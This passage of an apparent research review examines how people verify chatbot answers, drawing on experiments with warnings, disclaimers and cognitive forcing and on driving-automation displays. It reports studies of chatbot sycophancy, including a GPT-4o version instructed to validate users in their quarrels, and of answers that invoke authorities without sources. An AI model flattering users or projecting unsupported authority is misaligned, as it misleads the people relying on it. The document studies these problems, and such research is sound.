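Designers can also leave the model as it is and change the task, for example by making answers easier to check. A link to a source tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, and Blanchard and colleagues argue that this is because it gives the user something to compare the claim with. An explanation without a source may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

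Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept an answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using decisions about nutrition in which some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Participants either made their own decision before seeing the suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation with each suggestion did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

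The first of these versions closely resembles the two-stage test, which means that many experiments on displays have applied cognitive forcing to every participant, even those who saw no display. Such an experiment could make a display look less useful than it would be in a product, where nothing makes people think first. It could also make the display look more useful, if people notice a cue only after forming their own view.

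Few people would put up with a chatbot that made them guess the answer before it responded to each question, and for many questions they would have no guess. The method seems better suited to a narrow tool for trained staff, such as a program that suggests diagnoses, because the employer can require staff to guess first and a mistake can do serious harm.

### Who checks, and when

All these proposals depend on what makes people check an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. A button beside the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

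Most participants behaved the same way throughout. Eighty-two opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only the other 54 checked some answers but not others. But when asked afterwards how they had decided, 115 described checking only under certain conditions.

People were not measurably more or less likely to open a website when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. The estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with the odds of opening one being anywhere from about 40% lower to about two-thirds higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. General trust in chatbots mattered far more. The odds of opening a website were about 15 times lower for a participant one standard deviation more trusting than another.

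Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they asked about it after the six questions. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three errors had good reason to report less trust, so low trust may be a result of checking as well as a cause of it. The sample was also unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

Checking answers did not reliably help. People who opened more websites were no more accurate, which the researchers attribute to the influence of seeing the chatbot's answer first. It may also be because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. The researchers also suggest that users verify answers with a second AI system, because participants who tended to do so scored higher. But individual participants did no better on the questions where they used other AI systems more than usual,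 so the higher scores may reflect the kind of person who consults several systems.

The chatbot's answers included links, but these accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Designers therefore cannot assume that people will follow links, although participants may have used them less here because the search button was an easy alternative. Half the participants used a chatbot that wrote with emojis and enthusiastic phrases. They were more likely to agree with its wrong answers than people who used the neutral version, although they checked answers no less often. A developer could remove that influence by changing the model's tone, without adding anything to the screen.

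The experiment complicates the arguments both for and against displays. Yazan and colleagues had made the right and wrong answers similar in structure, so participants had little information to help them tell which were right, and an indicator is meant to provide such information. However, 63 people never looked beyond the chatbot and its AI rivals, even though every page had a search button. They would probably also miss an indicator that requires a click.

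Users do question some AI answers in real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from two public collections. In about three quarters of the pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those pairs, the user asked for support, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer.

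That figure is not the share of answers that people check, because it leaves out every answer that ended a conversation, and satisfied people probably often stop there. It also doesn't count anyone who looked the claim up in another tab. A language model assigned the labels. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

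The answers gave people little to check. Nearly a third (31.9%) appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The ratio of appeals to web addresses is therefore about 24 to 1, or about 16 to 1 after correcting for false detections of appeals. Some of the gap comes from incomplete records. In the data from the search service Perplexity, 39.8% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no source saved, though users may have seen one. The conversations also end in October 2025, and chatbots that search the web by default may now show more links. Even so, mentioning "an official notice" without linking to it makes an answer sound more authoritative without giving the user a way to check it.

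The features of an answer predicted the user's reply only slightly better than chance, and the topic and purpose of the conversation predicted it somewhat better. Conversations with a lot of checking and disputing were more than twice as common in technical help as in writing. This makes sense, because a programmer can run the code and see it fail.

Biswas and Lin also found that some conversations contained far more checking and disputing than others, but differences between conversations accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Most of the variation was between replies within the same conversation. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, most of the variation in opening websites was between people. Six similar quiz questions in a row may encourage people to treat them all the same way, while an actual conversation moves between more and less important topics. The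 two measures are not strictly comparable, but the results from real conversations make it less likely that checking is a fixed habit that nothing on the screen could change.

### Who answers for an error

Courts have had to decide who is responsible when someone does not check a chatbot's output. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told the passenger, even though the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. But courts have expected lawyers to check. A federal judge sanctioned those who filed the invented citations described at the start of this subject, and other courts have also treated fabricated citations as a failure to verify.

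Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility appears to depend on how organisations and professionals verify what their AI systems produce, and not merely on whether they disclosed that errors were possible. Some users still bear responsibility, as the lawyers' cases show, and Blanchard and colleagues do not argue otherwise. Unlike the passenger, the lawyers had a professional duty to check. Knowing about the risk has not been enough to make lawyers check. By May 2026, a public database had recorded 1,434 court cases involving AI-invented material.

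Liability affects who has a reason to prevent wrong answers, though it does not help anyone recognise them. An airline that pays for its chatbot's mistakes can restrict it to quoting the published policy, send difficult questions to staff or show the relevant rule beside each answer, and it has a reason to find out which of these works. The employee who asks a general chatbot about rent is in a weaker position, because no employer or tax authority has offered the chatbot as its own adviser, and a ruling about an airline's own website does not settle what the chatbot's developer owes the employee.

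### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

- Does a general warning lead people to check more of the wrong answers, or does it make them warier of everything, or do they stop noticing it? Its defenders need the first of these to be true.
- Can a cue about a single answer track errors closely enough to make up for the ones it leaves unmarked? If it cannot, a notice that makes no claim about the answer is safer.
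- Do people who never open a second source look at an indicator that is already in front of them? If they don't, displays will mostly help people who were checking anyway, and a better model or a forced pause would do more for the rest.
- Do the limits that developers write down reach users through employers and other deployers? If they do, low readership is a poor argument against documentation.
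- Do people stop watching as a system becomes more reliable, and can a display or training prevent it? Drivers of partly automated cars have faced this problem for longer than users of chatbots.
- Does a displayed reason match what produced the answer? If it often doesn't, showing reasons could increase reliance on wrong answers, and the case for a plain warning becomes stronger.

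## Evidence from driving automation

Gentile models a better chatbot interface on a car that shows the driver what it has detected and how it is responding. Researchers have tested such displays on drivers for about twenty years, mostly in simulators, so there is evidence on whether they improve reliance in driving. It is harder to say whether the results apply to conversation with a chatbot, because a driver can also see the road directly.

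### Partial automation and mode confusion

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a constant gap behind a slower vehicle. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes it as a convenience rather than a safety system, which is why it does not use the full force of the brakes. Lane keeping assistance steers the car. A car with both systems on has partial automation, which engineers classify as "Level 2". The driver does not have to steer or brake most of the time, but must keep watching the road and be ready to take over.

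Many drivers stop watching the road when driver assistance systems are on. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, cites recordings of everyday driving in which people were five times as likely to browse on their phones with both systems on as with them off.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as types of road, speeds and weather, for which its makers designed it. Heavy rain that blocks the radar may take a car outside that domain. But cruise control can also fail inside its domain, on a dry motorway, if the car ahead brakes harder than the system can. The driver has minutes of notice from the rain, though it only makes a failure more likely, whereas the braking car directly and visibly causes one.

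Drivers also need to know what is switched on. Mode confusion is misjudging which functions are active, or overlooking one. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent cars that come with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. It found that 17.1% believed their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% believed it had no lane keeping. The researchers identified the cars' features from a catalogue and didn't inspect the cars, so some of these owners may have been right. Owners who were both correct and confident tended to mention having used the system, clear feedback in the car or an explanation from the dealer, but this doesn't establish that feedback was the reason. The paper also reports that experiments on interface design have had mixed results, although poor interfaces consistently make mode confusion worse.

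People also infer what a system can do from its name. DeGuzman describes an experiment by Singer and Jenness in which some drivers learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from optimistic materials, and others learned about "DriveAssist" from more realistic ones. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to expect the car to handle situations beyond its abilities, and spent more time with their hands off the wheel. This is evidence that a statement of purpose can affect behaviour, at least when it is the first thing people learn about a system.

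Visible activity may have a similar effect. Flannagan and other researchers at the University of Michigan compared a system that continuously centred the car in its lane with one that intervened only near the edge. Drivers seemed to think the centring system was more capable, perhaps because they saw it act more often. A chatbot that constantly shows its searches and steps might likewise seem more capable than it is.

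### A display of the braking limit

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested something close to Gentile's idea. (Lee also co-wrote the review of trust in automation with See.) They had 24 people drive a simulator in which cruise control could brake at no more than 0.28 g, about a third of the car's braking power. They told every driver about this limit. One group also had a seven-inch screen on the dashboard, showing a yellow shape that changed with three quantities:

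- Headway is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. As it shrank, the shape moved down the screen.
- Time to collision is the same distance divided by the difference between the two speeds. As it shrank, the shape grew taller.
- The difference in speed set the width. The faster the driver was closing on the car ahead, the wider the shape.

A driver travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 15, has a headway of 1.5 seconds and would hit it in 6 seconds if neither changed speed. The display showed a triangle, like a yield sign, which became a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Fixed dashed lines marked where cruise control would reach its braking limit, so a driver could watch the shape grow towards those lines.

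In the traffic drives, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than cruise control could. Drivers without the display took longer to brake as these failures became more severe. Those with it braked sooner, after about the same delay whatever the severity, and responded to more of the failures. They had no collisions, while the other group had five. When nothing was failing, both groups kept cruise control on for about two-thirds of the time, with no measurable difference between them. The display therefore seems to have helped drivers respond to failures without discouraging them from using cruise control the rest of the time, which is what calibrated reliance requires. However, the study was small and could have missed a modest drop in use.

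Seppelt and Lee also checked whether the display was distracting. While driving, people listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In the drives with rain, drivers with the display began answering after 2.86 seconds on average, compared with 4.06 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. The display apparently made following the car ahead less demanding.

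The display brought no measurable benefit when cruise control failed in rain. The radar stopped detecting the car ahead for up to about five seconds at a time, so cruise control sped up. As the rain grew heavier, the shape on the display faded from yellow to grey, and it froze whenever the radar lost contact. Most drivers had already switched cruise control off, which left only 46 braking responses to compare. Seppelt and Lee also suspect that the fading colour hid the freezing, which was the more informative sign.

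Even in traffic, the evidence is limited. Across both kinds of drive, the mix of safe and unsafe interventions did not differ significantly between the groups. Each drive contained up to 44 failures in 20 minutes, far more than drivers would encounter on a road. The researchers had also asked everyone to keep a precise headway, which may have made failures easier to notice. They expect the display to help more when failures are rare, because drivers then pay less attention to the automation. But drivers might also stop looking at a display that had shown nothing unusual for months.

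### Continuous information or a warning

The first experiment compared the display with no display, so it couldn't show that informing drivers works better than warning them. *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (Seppelt, 2009), a doctoral dissertation, proposed a continuous display that would inform drivers about the automation's purpose, process and performance by showing how the current situation affected what the automation could do.

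Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, report two experiments with 48 drivers in a simulator. The first compared cruise control that gave separate warnings with cruise control that continuously showed its state relative to its limits. Drivers with continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, acted before failures more often and understood the system better. The second compared visual, sound and combined displays, and the combined display did best. Seppelt and Lee caution that the benefits depend on keeping the display simple enough that it doesn't distract drivers from the road.

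The design that did worse in that comparison was a warning that comes on when there is a problem. Its nearest equivalent in a chatbot is a flag on a doubtful answer, not a permanent notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The experiments did not test a permanent notice, which in a car would be like a dashboard sticker saying that cruise control has limits. Their results suggest that showing a limit getting closer works better than announcing that the car has reached it, provided something can measure how close the limit is.

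*From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a simulator experiment with 48 participants, studied "silent" failures, in which the automation can no longer handle the situation but gives no alert. These resemble a wrong answer from a chatbot more closely than failures that set off an alarm do. The experiment tested interfaces meant to help drivers anticipate what would happen next. The interfaces were linked to better situational awareness, which in turn predicted earlier and more successful takeovers. This was a statistical analysis of how the measures varied together, so it is weaker evidence that the interfaces improved takeovers by raising awareness than an experiment that changed awareness directly would be. Drivers were also more aware at night but trusted the system less, so a trust rating would again have been a poor guide to how well they were prepared.

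### How, why and when

Gentile wants the interface to communicate both what the system is doing and why. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested the two kinds of message separately and together. In the study, 64 students drove a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both and a fourth heard nothing.

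The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The groups differed only in how often drivers strayed over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only how the car was acting did so 2.81 times on average, and those who also heard why did so 1.06 times. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing no message. Drivers liked the reason alone best and the combined message worst, even though those who heard the combined message drove most safely.

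Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. They think the combined message was too much to take in at once. If the first explanation is right, a chatbot's action line, such as "Searching 14 sources", could similarly lead users to think they have nothing left to do.

This one result can't support much. A difference as large as the one in road-edge excursions would arise by chance in about 1% of tests, so about 6% of experiments with six independent measures would find at least one difference that large by chance. The study also did not test calibrated reliance, because the car braked for real hazards and drivers had no bad decisions to reject. It is better evidence that people may dislike the more useful message than of which message a chatbot should show.

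The timing of a message matters too. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) distinguishes explanations that come before, during and after the event they explain. Koo and colleagues gave their explanations before the car braked, and the yellow shape was visible throughout. *When2Talk* (2026), which studies when a car's voice assistant should speak, cites research in which people's opinions of an explanation varied with its timing, whether it was correct, how risky the situation seemed and how hard the driving was. It also cites evidence that speech can increase trust and make a car seem more human. These changes in attitude may or may not help drivers take over at the right moment.

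In a car, an explanation after the event comes too late to prevent a crash. A chatbot's answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it, so an explanation shown below the answer can still be in time if the user sees it before deciding what to do.

### Teaching limits or responsibility

DeGuzman's research casts doubt on the idea that people rely on a system appropriately once they know its limits. It compared two training videos, each about eight minutes long. One listed 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control may not work and 21 in which lane keeping may not. The other focused on the driver's responsibility and showed only two situations, each acted out once with the driver looking at a phone and crashing, and once with the driver watching the road and avoiding the crash.

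In an online experiment, 61 people watched dashcam clips and described what they would do with both systems on. Both videos lowered trust during clips where the driver needed to take over. But people who had seen the limits video also had less trust during clips where the car could cope, and were more inclined to say they would take over whatever the situation. Critics of general warnings worry about such indiscriminate caution, but here a detailed and accurate list produced it. The caution had faded when participants returned at least four weeks later.

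DeGuzman then tested behaviour in a simulator, using slightly altered videos. Of the 40 drivers, 13 saw the limits video, 13 saw the responsibility video and 14 had no training. An attention monitor showed every driver an alert after three seconds of looking away from the road and beeped after four. The drivers also had a tempting side task, searching through phrases on a screen.

Before any sign of a hazard, the responsibility group made 75% fewer glances of three seconds or more at the side task than the untrained group, and 65% fewer than the limits group. They also took over sooner than the other two groups when a hazard developed. The limits video did not measurably improve attention or takeovers compared with no training.

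The result is less impressive as evidence of calibrated reliance. Each driver met eight hazards, and cruise control could handle half of them. Drivers took over more often for the hazards it could not handle, but training did not measurably change that difference, and the responsibility group also took over earlier for hazards it could handle. The video seems to have made people more watchful in general rather than better at recognising when the car would fail. Watching the road is always worthwhile in a partly automated car, and an unnecessary takeover usually does little harm. For a chatbot user, the equivalent would be checking every answer, which would use up much of the time the tool saves. The training also did not measurably widen the smallest gap between the driver's car and the one ahead, the study's overall indicator of safety.

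Defenders of on-screen limits can reply that DeGuzman tested a lesson rather than a display, since people had to remember a long list and match it to the road later. In Seppelt and Lee's experiment, every driver had learned the 0.28 g figure beforehand, and the group that could also see the limit approaching braked sooner. DeGuzman cites another simulator study in which drivers who knew that cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. Drivers may therefore benefit from being told one relevant limit even if a list of 41 does not help them.

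The limits video may also have failed to teach the limits. DeGuzman tested the drivers' knowledge one and a half to two hours after training, and the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. If the limits group had learned little, the experiment is better evidence about how to teach limits than about whether knowing them helps. The videos also differed in style. One used moving scenes with crashes and the other used still pictures, and DeGuzman acknowledges that people may have paid more attention to the moving scenes.

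These replies weaken the result, but the problem remains. On a test track, Victor and colleagues trained drivers in a classroom on the limits of a car that could control its own speed and steering, and reminded them to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 30% hit an inflatable car standing in their path. Many of them later told interviewers that they had trusted or expected the car to handle it. A driver who knows that a system has limits may still not recognise one in time, and even a driver who is watching the road can misread what is about to happen.

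DeGuzman suggests combining training on a system's limits with information about the driver's role. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the combination led people to use and trust adaptive cruise control more than training on limits alone did. That might prevent the disuse that a list of limits can cause, but more use is an improvement only if people use the system in the right places.

A sense of responsibility may also depend on more than what the interface shows. In a simulator study of partial automation, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found that drivers' sense of responsibility depended more on expecting to be accountable for an untrustworthy system than on how they and the system shared control. Chatbot users vary a great deal in whether they expect to be accountable. A person filling in their own tax return expects to answer for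 it, while an employee who passes on a summary may not.

### Where a chatbot differs from a car

Seppelt and Lee could draw their dashed lines because engineers had fixed the braking limit and a radar could measure the distance and speed of the car ahead. Nobody can draw such a line for a general chatbot, because its abilities are uneven. It may solve a difficult mathematical problem and then misstate an airline's refund rule. Users have no single measure they can check to see whether the next question is closer to the limit of its abilities than the last.

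Some of an LLM's limits are measurable, however. Software can record whether the model searched the web, when its training data ends and whether a long file fitted into the amount of text it can process at once. An interface can display these facts without relying on the model's judgement of itself. The display could also prevent mode confusion, which is one of the problems that carries over most directly from driving automation. In a chatbot, mode confusion occurs when a user believes that an answer came from a web search but the model wrote it without searching.

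For most other errors, the rain drives are a better comparison than the traffic drives. The rain made failure more likely without showing when it would happen, and the display took its data from the radar that was failing. A language model's confidence figure for its own answer has a similar weakness, because whatever caused the error may also distort the figure. The rain result is weak evidence that such displays fail, because most drivers had switched cruise control off. But those drivers could see the rain, which gave them a good reason to switch it off, and a chatbot user has no comparable visible warning.

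Drivers can also check a display against the road. When the yellow shape indicated that the car ahead was braking, a driver could glance up and see it, and some of the shape's value may have come from prompting that glance. In an experiment by He, Kanaan and Donmez that DeGuzman describes, drivers kept larger gaps when a display added information about the surrounding traffic to information about the system's capability and a request to take over. Chatbot users can similarly check a claim against its source, but they have to open the source and understand it, and many do not.

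Drivers also find out quickly whether they were right. Seppelt and Lee pointed out the dashed lines without explaining them, but drivers could learn what they meant by watching the shape reach the lines as the gap closed. People who act on bad tax advice may never find out, or may find out a year later, when they are unlikely to remember what the indicator showed. A chatbot's indicators therefore have to be understandable from the start.

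Drivers learn imperfectly from experience with automation. In an NHTSA study of early owners of adaptive cruise control, only two participants understood that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles. Drivers seldom learn about a limit they have not encountered, and they can overreact to those they have. At the same level of failure, drivers in Seppelt and Lee's simulator relied on cruise control less while conditions were improving than they had while conditions were getting worse, so their reliance recovered more slowly than the system did.

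Drivers in the experiment by Koo and colleagues had about a second to absorb a message while steering, but a chatbot user reading an answer about rent can spend a minute considering a reason. The annoyance caused by hearing both messages may not carry over to a screen, where people can skip what they don't need. But nothing forces chatbot users to read the messages, whereas a driver who ignores a closing gap soon has to brake.

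Finally, a chatbot explains itself in words, which can be convincing whether or not they are right, whereas the yellow shape was calculated directly from speed and distance. Cars are starting to get conversational assistants with the same problem, and *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that plausible wording can change people's confidence without any change in competence. It cites research in which passengers negotiated with a car. Favourable ratings went along with attempts to get round the car's refusal to speed, so satisfied passengers were not necessarily relying on it appropriately.

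### The uses most like driving

The comparison is closest where software can measure something relevant, the user has an independent view and errors show up soon. These conditions vary from one use of an LLM to another:

| Use | What software could measure | What the user can check against | When an error is likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that has automated tests | Which tests pass, and which parts of the program they cover | The running program | Within minutes, if a test covers it |
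| Summarising a document the user has open | Whether the whole document fitted into the model's input | The document | As soon as the user compares them |
| Answering from a company's published policy | Whether the system found a relevant passage | The policy page | When the company applies the policy |
| Advising on tax from general knowledge | Whether the model searched, and which country and year the user gave | Official guidance, if the user looks for it | Months later, or never |
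| Translating into a language the user cannot read | Little that bears on accuracy | Another translator | When a reader complains, if one does |

Programming with tests is probably the closest match to partly automated driving. Test results give programmers a check that does not depend on the model's explanation, and programmers see enough failures to learn what the indicators mean. The match is still incomplete, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a program can pass them all and still be insecure. An agent with a limited set of tools may also resemble a partly automated car, if someone is watching and can stop an action before it takes effect.

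The comparison with driving is much weaker for tax advice and for translation into an unfamiliar language. People most need help from the screen in these uses because they can check so little for themselves. A driver who distrusts a display can watch the road instead, but someone who cannot read a translation has only the information the system provides, unless they ask another translator.

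## Do general warnings change what users do?

A fixed notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" can accompany any answer because, unlike a driving display, it doesn't need a sensor. Its defenders hope it makes people check more and reject more wrong answers. Experiments since 2024 show that warnings can change what people think of a chatbot or its answers, but the evidence that they change decisions is much weaker.

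### Warning people about flattery

The largest of these experiments concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them even when the users are in the wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. After eight exchanges, participants rated the chatbot, judged how far they had been in the right, and said whether they ought to apologise or otherwise make amends.

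One group saw no notice. The others had a banner above the chat throughout, in one of three versions:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A statement that the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The same statement, followed by a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain banner, which is close to what disclosure laws require, had no detectable effect on anything. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered several ratings of the chatbot. Ratings of its moral trustworthiness fell by 0.16 to 0.18, and ratings of its competence and objectivity fell by 0.11. These figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, a d of 0.18 would be about a quarter of a point. In a randomly chosen pair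 of one warned and one unwarned participant, the warned one would be less trusting about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect.

The explicit warnings did not measurably change how much people thought they were in the right (d = -0.08 and -0.09) or how willing they were to make amends (d = 0.06 and -0.01). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, so they may give a false sense of protection.

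The figures support a weaker conclusion. The researchers decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the results ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The longest warning met that standard for willingness to make amends. But for people's belief that they were right, the results are compatible with improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20 from the two explicit warnings, though even 0.20 would be modest. The estimated change in that belief is also nearly as large as the change in ratings of competence, so the gap between perception and influence may be smaller than it looks.

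The experiment also can't show whether a warning improves calibrated reliance, because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Some participants were presumably in the right, so the chatbot's agreement with them was justified. A good warning would make people doubt unjustified agreement without losing confidence in justified agreement. Testing this would require some conversations with a more balanced model.

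Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Participants felt just as understood and cared for when a banner had warned them that the chatbot might validate them no matter what. People may also accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them.

### Asking people to verify

Bo and colleagues gave 400 people tasks with right answers so they could measure both overreliance and underreliance. They compared a disclaimer asking readers to verify the advice with highlighting uncertain words and with giving advice without directly stating the answer. In the bean-counting task, for example, this indirect advice set out the calculation but left the last step to the participant.

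| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: resisted bad advice | Beans: followed good advice | Beans: resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 74% | 47% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 80% | 42% |
| No direct answer | 58% | 63% | 45% | 55% |

The bean figures count people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

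All three designs made people resist bad advice more often in at least some comparisons, but people usually followed good advice less often too. With highlighting, for example, people resisted bad advice on the logic questions much more often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less, though that drop could be due to chance. The exception was the disclaimer on the logic questions, where people both resisted bad advice and followed good advice more often. The ratio of following good advice to following bad advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62, the only statistically significant improvement for any design on either task. In the bean task, the disclaimer raised the ratio only from 1.32 to 1.38, which could easily be due to chance.

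This result favors warnings, but it is a single result from a small amount of data. Each person answered only two logic questions, and the rise in following good advice, from 66% to 71%, could easily be chance. Bo and colleagues also tested the ratio twelve times, for three designs on the logic questions and under three definitions of reliance in the bean task. One result with p = 0.04 could well occur by chance in that many tests. People who saw the disclaimer did not get measurably more answers right than people who saw the advice alone.

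Users' confidence also suggests that the disclaimer made some readers examine the chatbot's argument. Among people who adopted its answer to a logic question, those who had seen the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good. No other design produced this pattern. The disclaimer added little to the time people spent on the advice, whereas leaving out the direct answer nearly doubled the relative time in the bean task.

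Stronger instructions to check AI advice have not reliably improved performance. In the four experiments reported in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), researchers told some participants at the start to remain sceptical and check each piece of advice, while others received only information. They then measured how well the person and the AI together distinguished one kind of case from another. The instruction helped in one experiment. In the other three, it made no difference or seemed to make performance slightly worse.

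### Warnings on true and false answers

A warning could also help by making false answers less believable without making true ones less believable. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed 419 people 18 questions with chatbot answers, of which six were true, six slightly false and six very false. In one example, the true answer gave a colour as white, the slightly false one as a "pale violet hue", and the very false one as neon green. Half the participants saw this warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

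On a five-point accuracy scale, the warning lowered the average rating of very false answers from 2.56 to 2.30 and of slightly false ones from 3.29 to 3.13. True answers scored 3.98 without it and 4.00 with it. The share of very false answers that people recognised as inaccurate rose from 48% to 57%, and the share of slightly false ones from 25% to 32%. Although the same warning appeared with every answer, it helped people tell true answers from false ones, presumably by prompting them to compare each answer with what they already knew.

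The improvement was small for slightly false answers, which matter most because they are the most like a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Even with the warning, people failed to recognise about two-thirds of them. The researchers had also prompted the model to invent falsehoods, and unintended errors may be harder to spot. Participants pressed "dislike" more often on false answers when they saw the warning, but they were no less likely to "like" or share them.

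In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people in Germany a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not measurably change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more. But everything in the chat was correct, so even a warning that made people doubt only false claims would have left its credibility unchanged. The experiment shows that this disclaimer did not cause general distrust, but not whether it would have helped people spot an error.

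The closest test of ChatGPT's own notice had a less favourable result. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had people read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." under the article. They agreed with the article's claims as much as people who saw no notice, and their trust in AI-generated information was not measurably lower. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the researchers calculated that the data on agreement were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one.

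Spearing and colleagues also tried showing readers a 174-word passage before the article that explained why AI systems produce biased or false statements. It lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not measurably reduce agreement with the article. In a second experiment, with a new article, they told some readers afterwards that fact-checkers had found parts of it misleading, and described the main criticisms of the theory. This did reduce agreement, and when readers also saw a warning beforehand, the article had no measurable influence. But writing such a correction requires knowing that the particular text is wrong, and people who write general notices don't know that.

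### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement may depend on whether people could find the error once a warning had made them look. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument, and common sense is enough to reject many of the very false answers that Nahar and colleagues used. Few people know enough economics to rebut a polished case for a tax policy, and Spearing and colleagues suggest this as a reason why lower trust did not weaken the article's influence. Judgements about oneself are even harder to check, because someone describing a quarrel has no correct answer to compare them with and usually wants to hear that they were right.

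The wording of the notice explains less, since advice to check did not consistently go with a benefit. The disclaimer that helped with the logic questions advised people to verify, while the banners about flattery only described the chatbot. But the warning that helped people recognise false answers was also a bare statement, and ChatGPT's notice, which does tell people to check, had no measurable effect. People in these experiments also could not follow such advice as they would at home. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could verify an answer only by thinking again.

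In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues came closer to observing people check answers. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of chatbot answers about travel and sleep. Half saw screens that also had source labels and a short panel saying that the answer might be incomplete and recommending authoritative sources or a professional. On a seven-point scale, stated intention to verify was 4.72 with the additions and 4.41 without them, while intention to rely on the answer was nearly the same (4.97 and 5.03). During the survey, 42% of the people who saw the additions opened a panel of source information at least once, compared with 27% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

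Opening that panel did little to check the answer, because the labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and users had no way to test the answer there. The study reports better "trust calibration", but its index only subtracts the intention to verify from the intention to rely, after putting both on the same scale. The index ignores whether the answers were right, so someone who distrusted every correct answer would score well. Yu and colleagues also tested the labels and the advice together, so the study can't show how much either contributed.

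In these studies, warnings tend to affect people's opinions of a chatbot and its answers more than what they do with the answers. In the flattery experiment, ratings of the chatbot changed more clearly than people's views of their quarrel. People rated false answers as less accurate but shared them just as readily. The main exception is the logic task, where the evidence is weakest.

All these experiments lasted a single session, whereas ChatGPT's users see its notice for months or years. Most of the answers above the notice are right, so users learn that ignoring it does no harm. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to disregard warnings that usually prove unfounded. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users or for tools that people open only occasionally. One such tool is the classroom chatbot in a trial they cite, where a disclaimer reduced students'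 reliance on wrong guidance. People can miss a notice even the first time they see it. In the sunscreen study, 55% of participants failed a check on whether they had been told about the chatbot's data sources, and the study found no effect even when they were excluded from the analysis.

### The wording people prefer

Many people may also learn nothing new from a general warning. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public service campaigns. Seventy per cent already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

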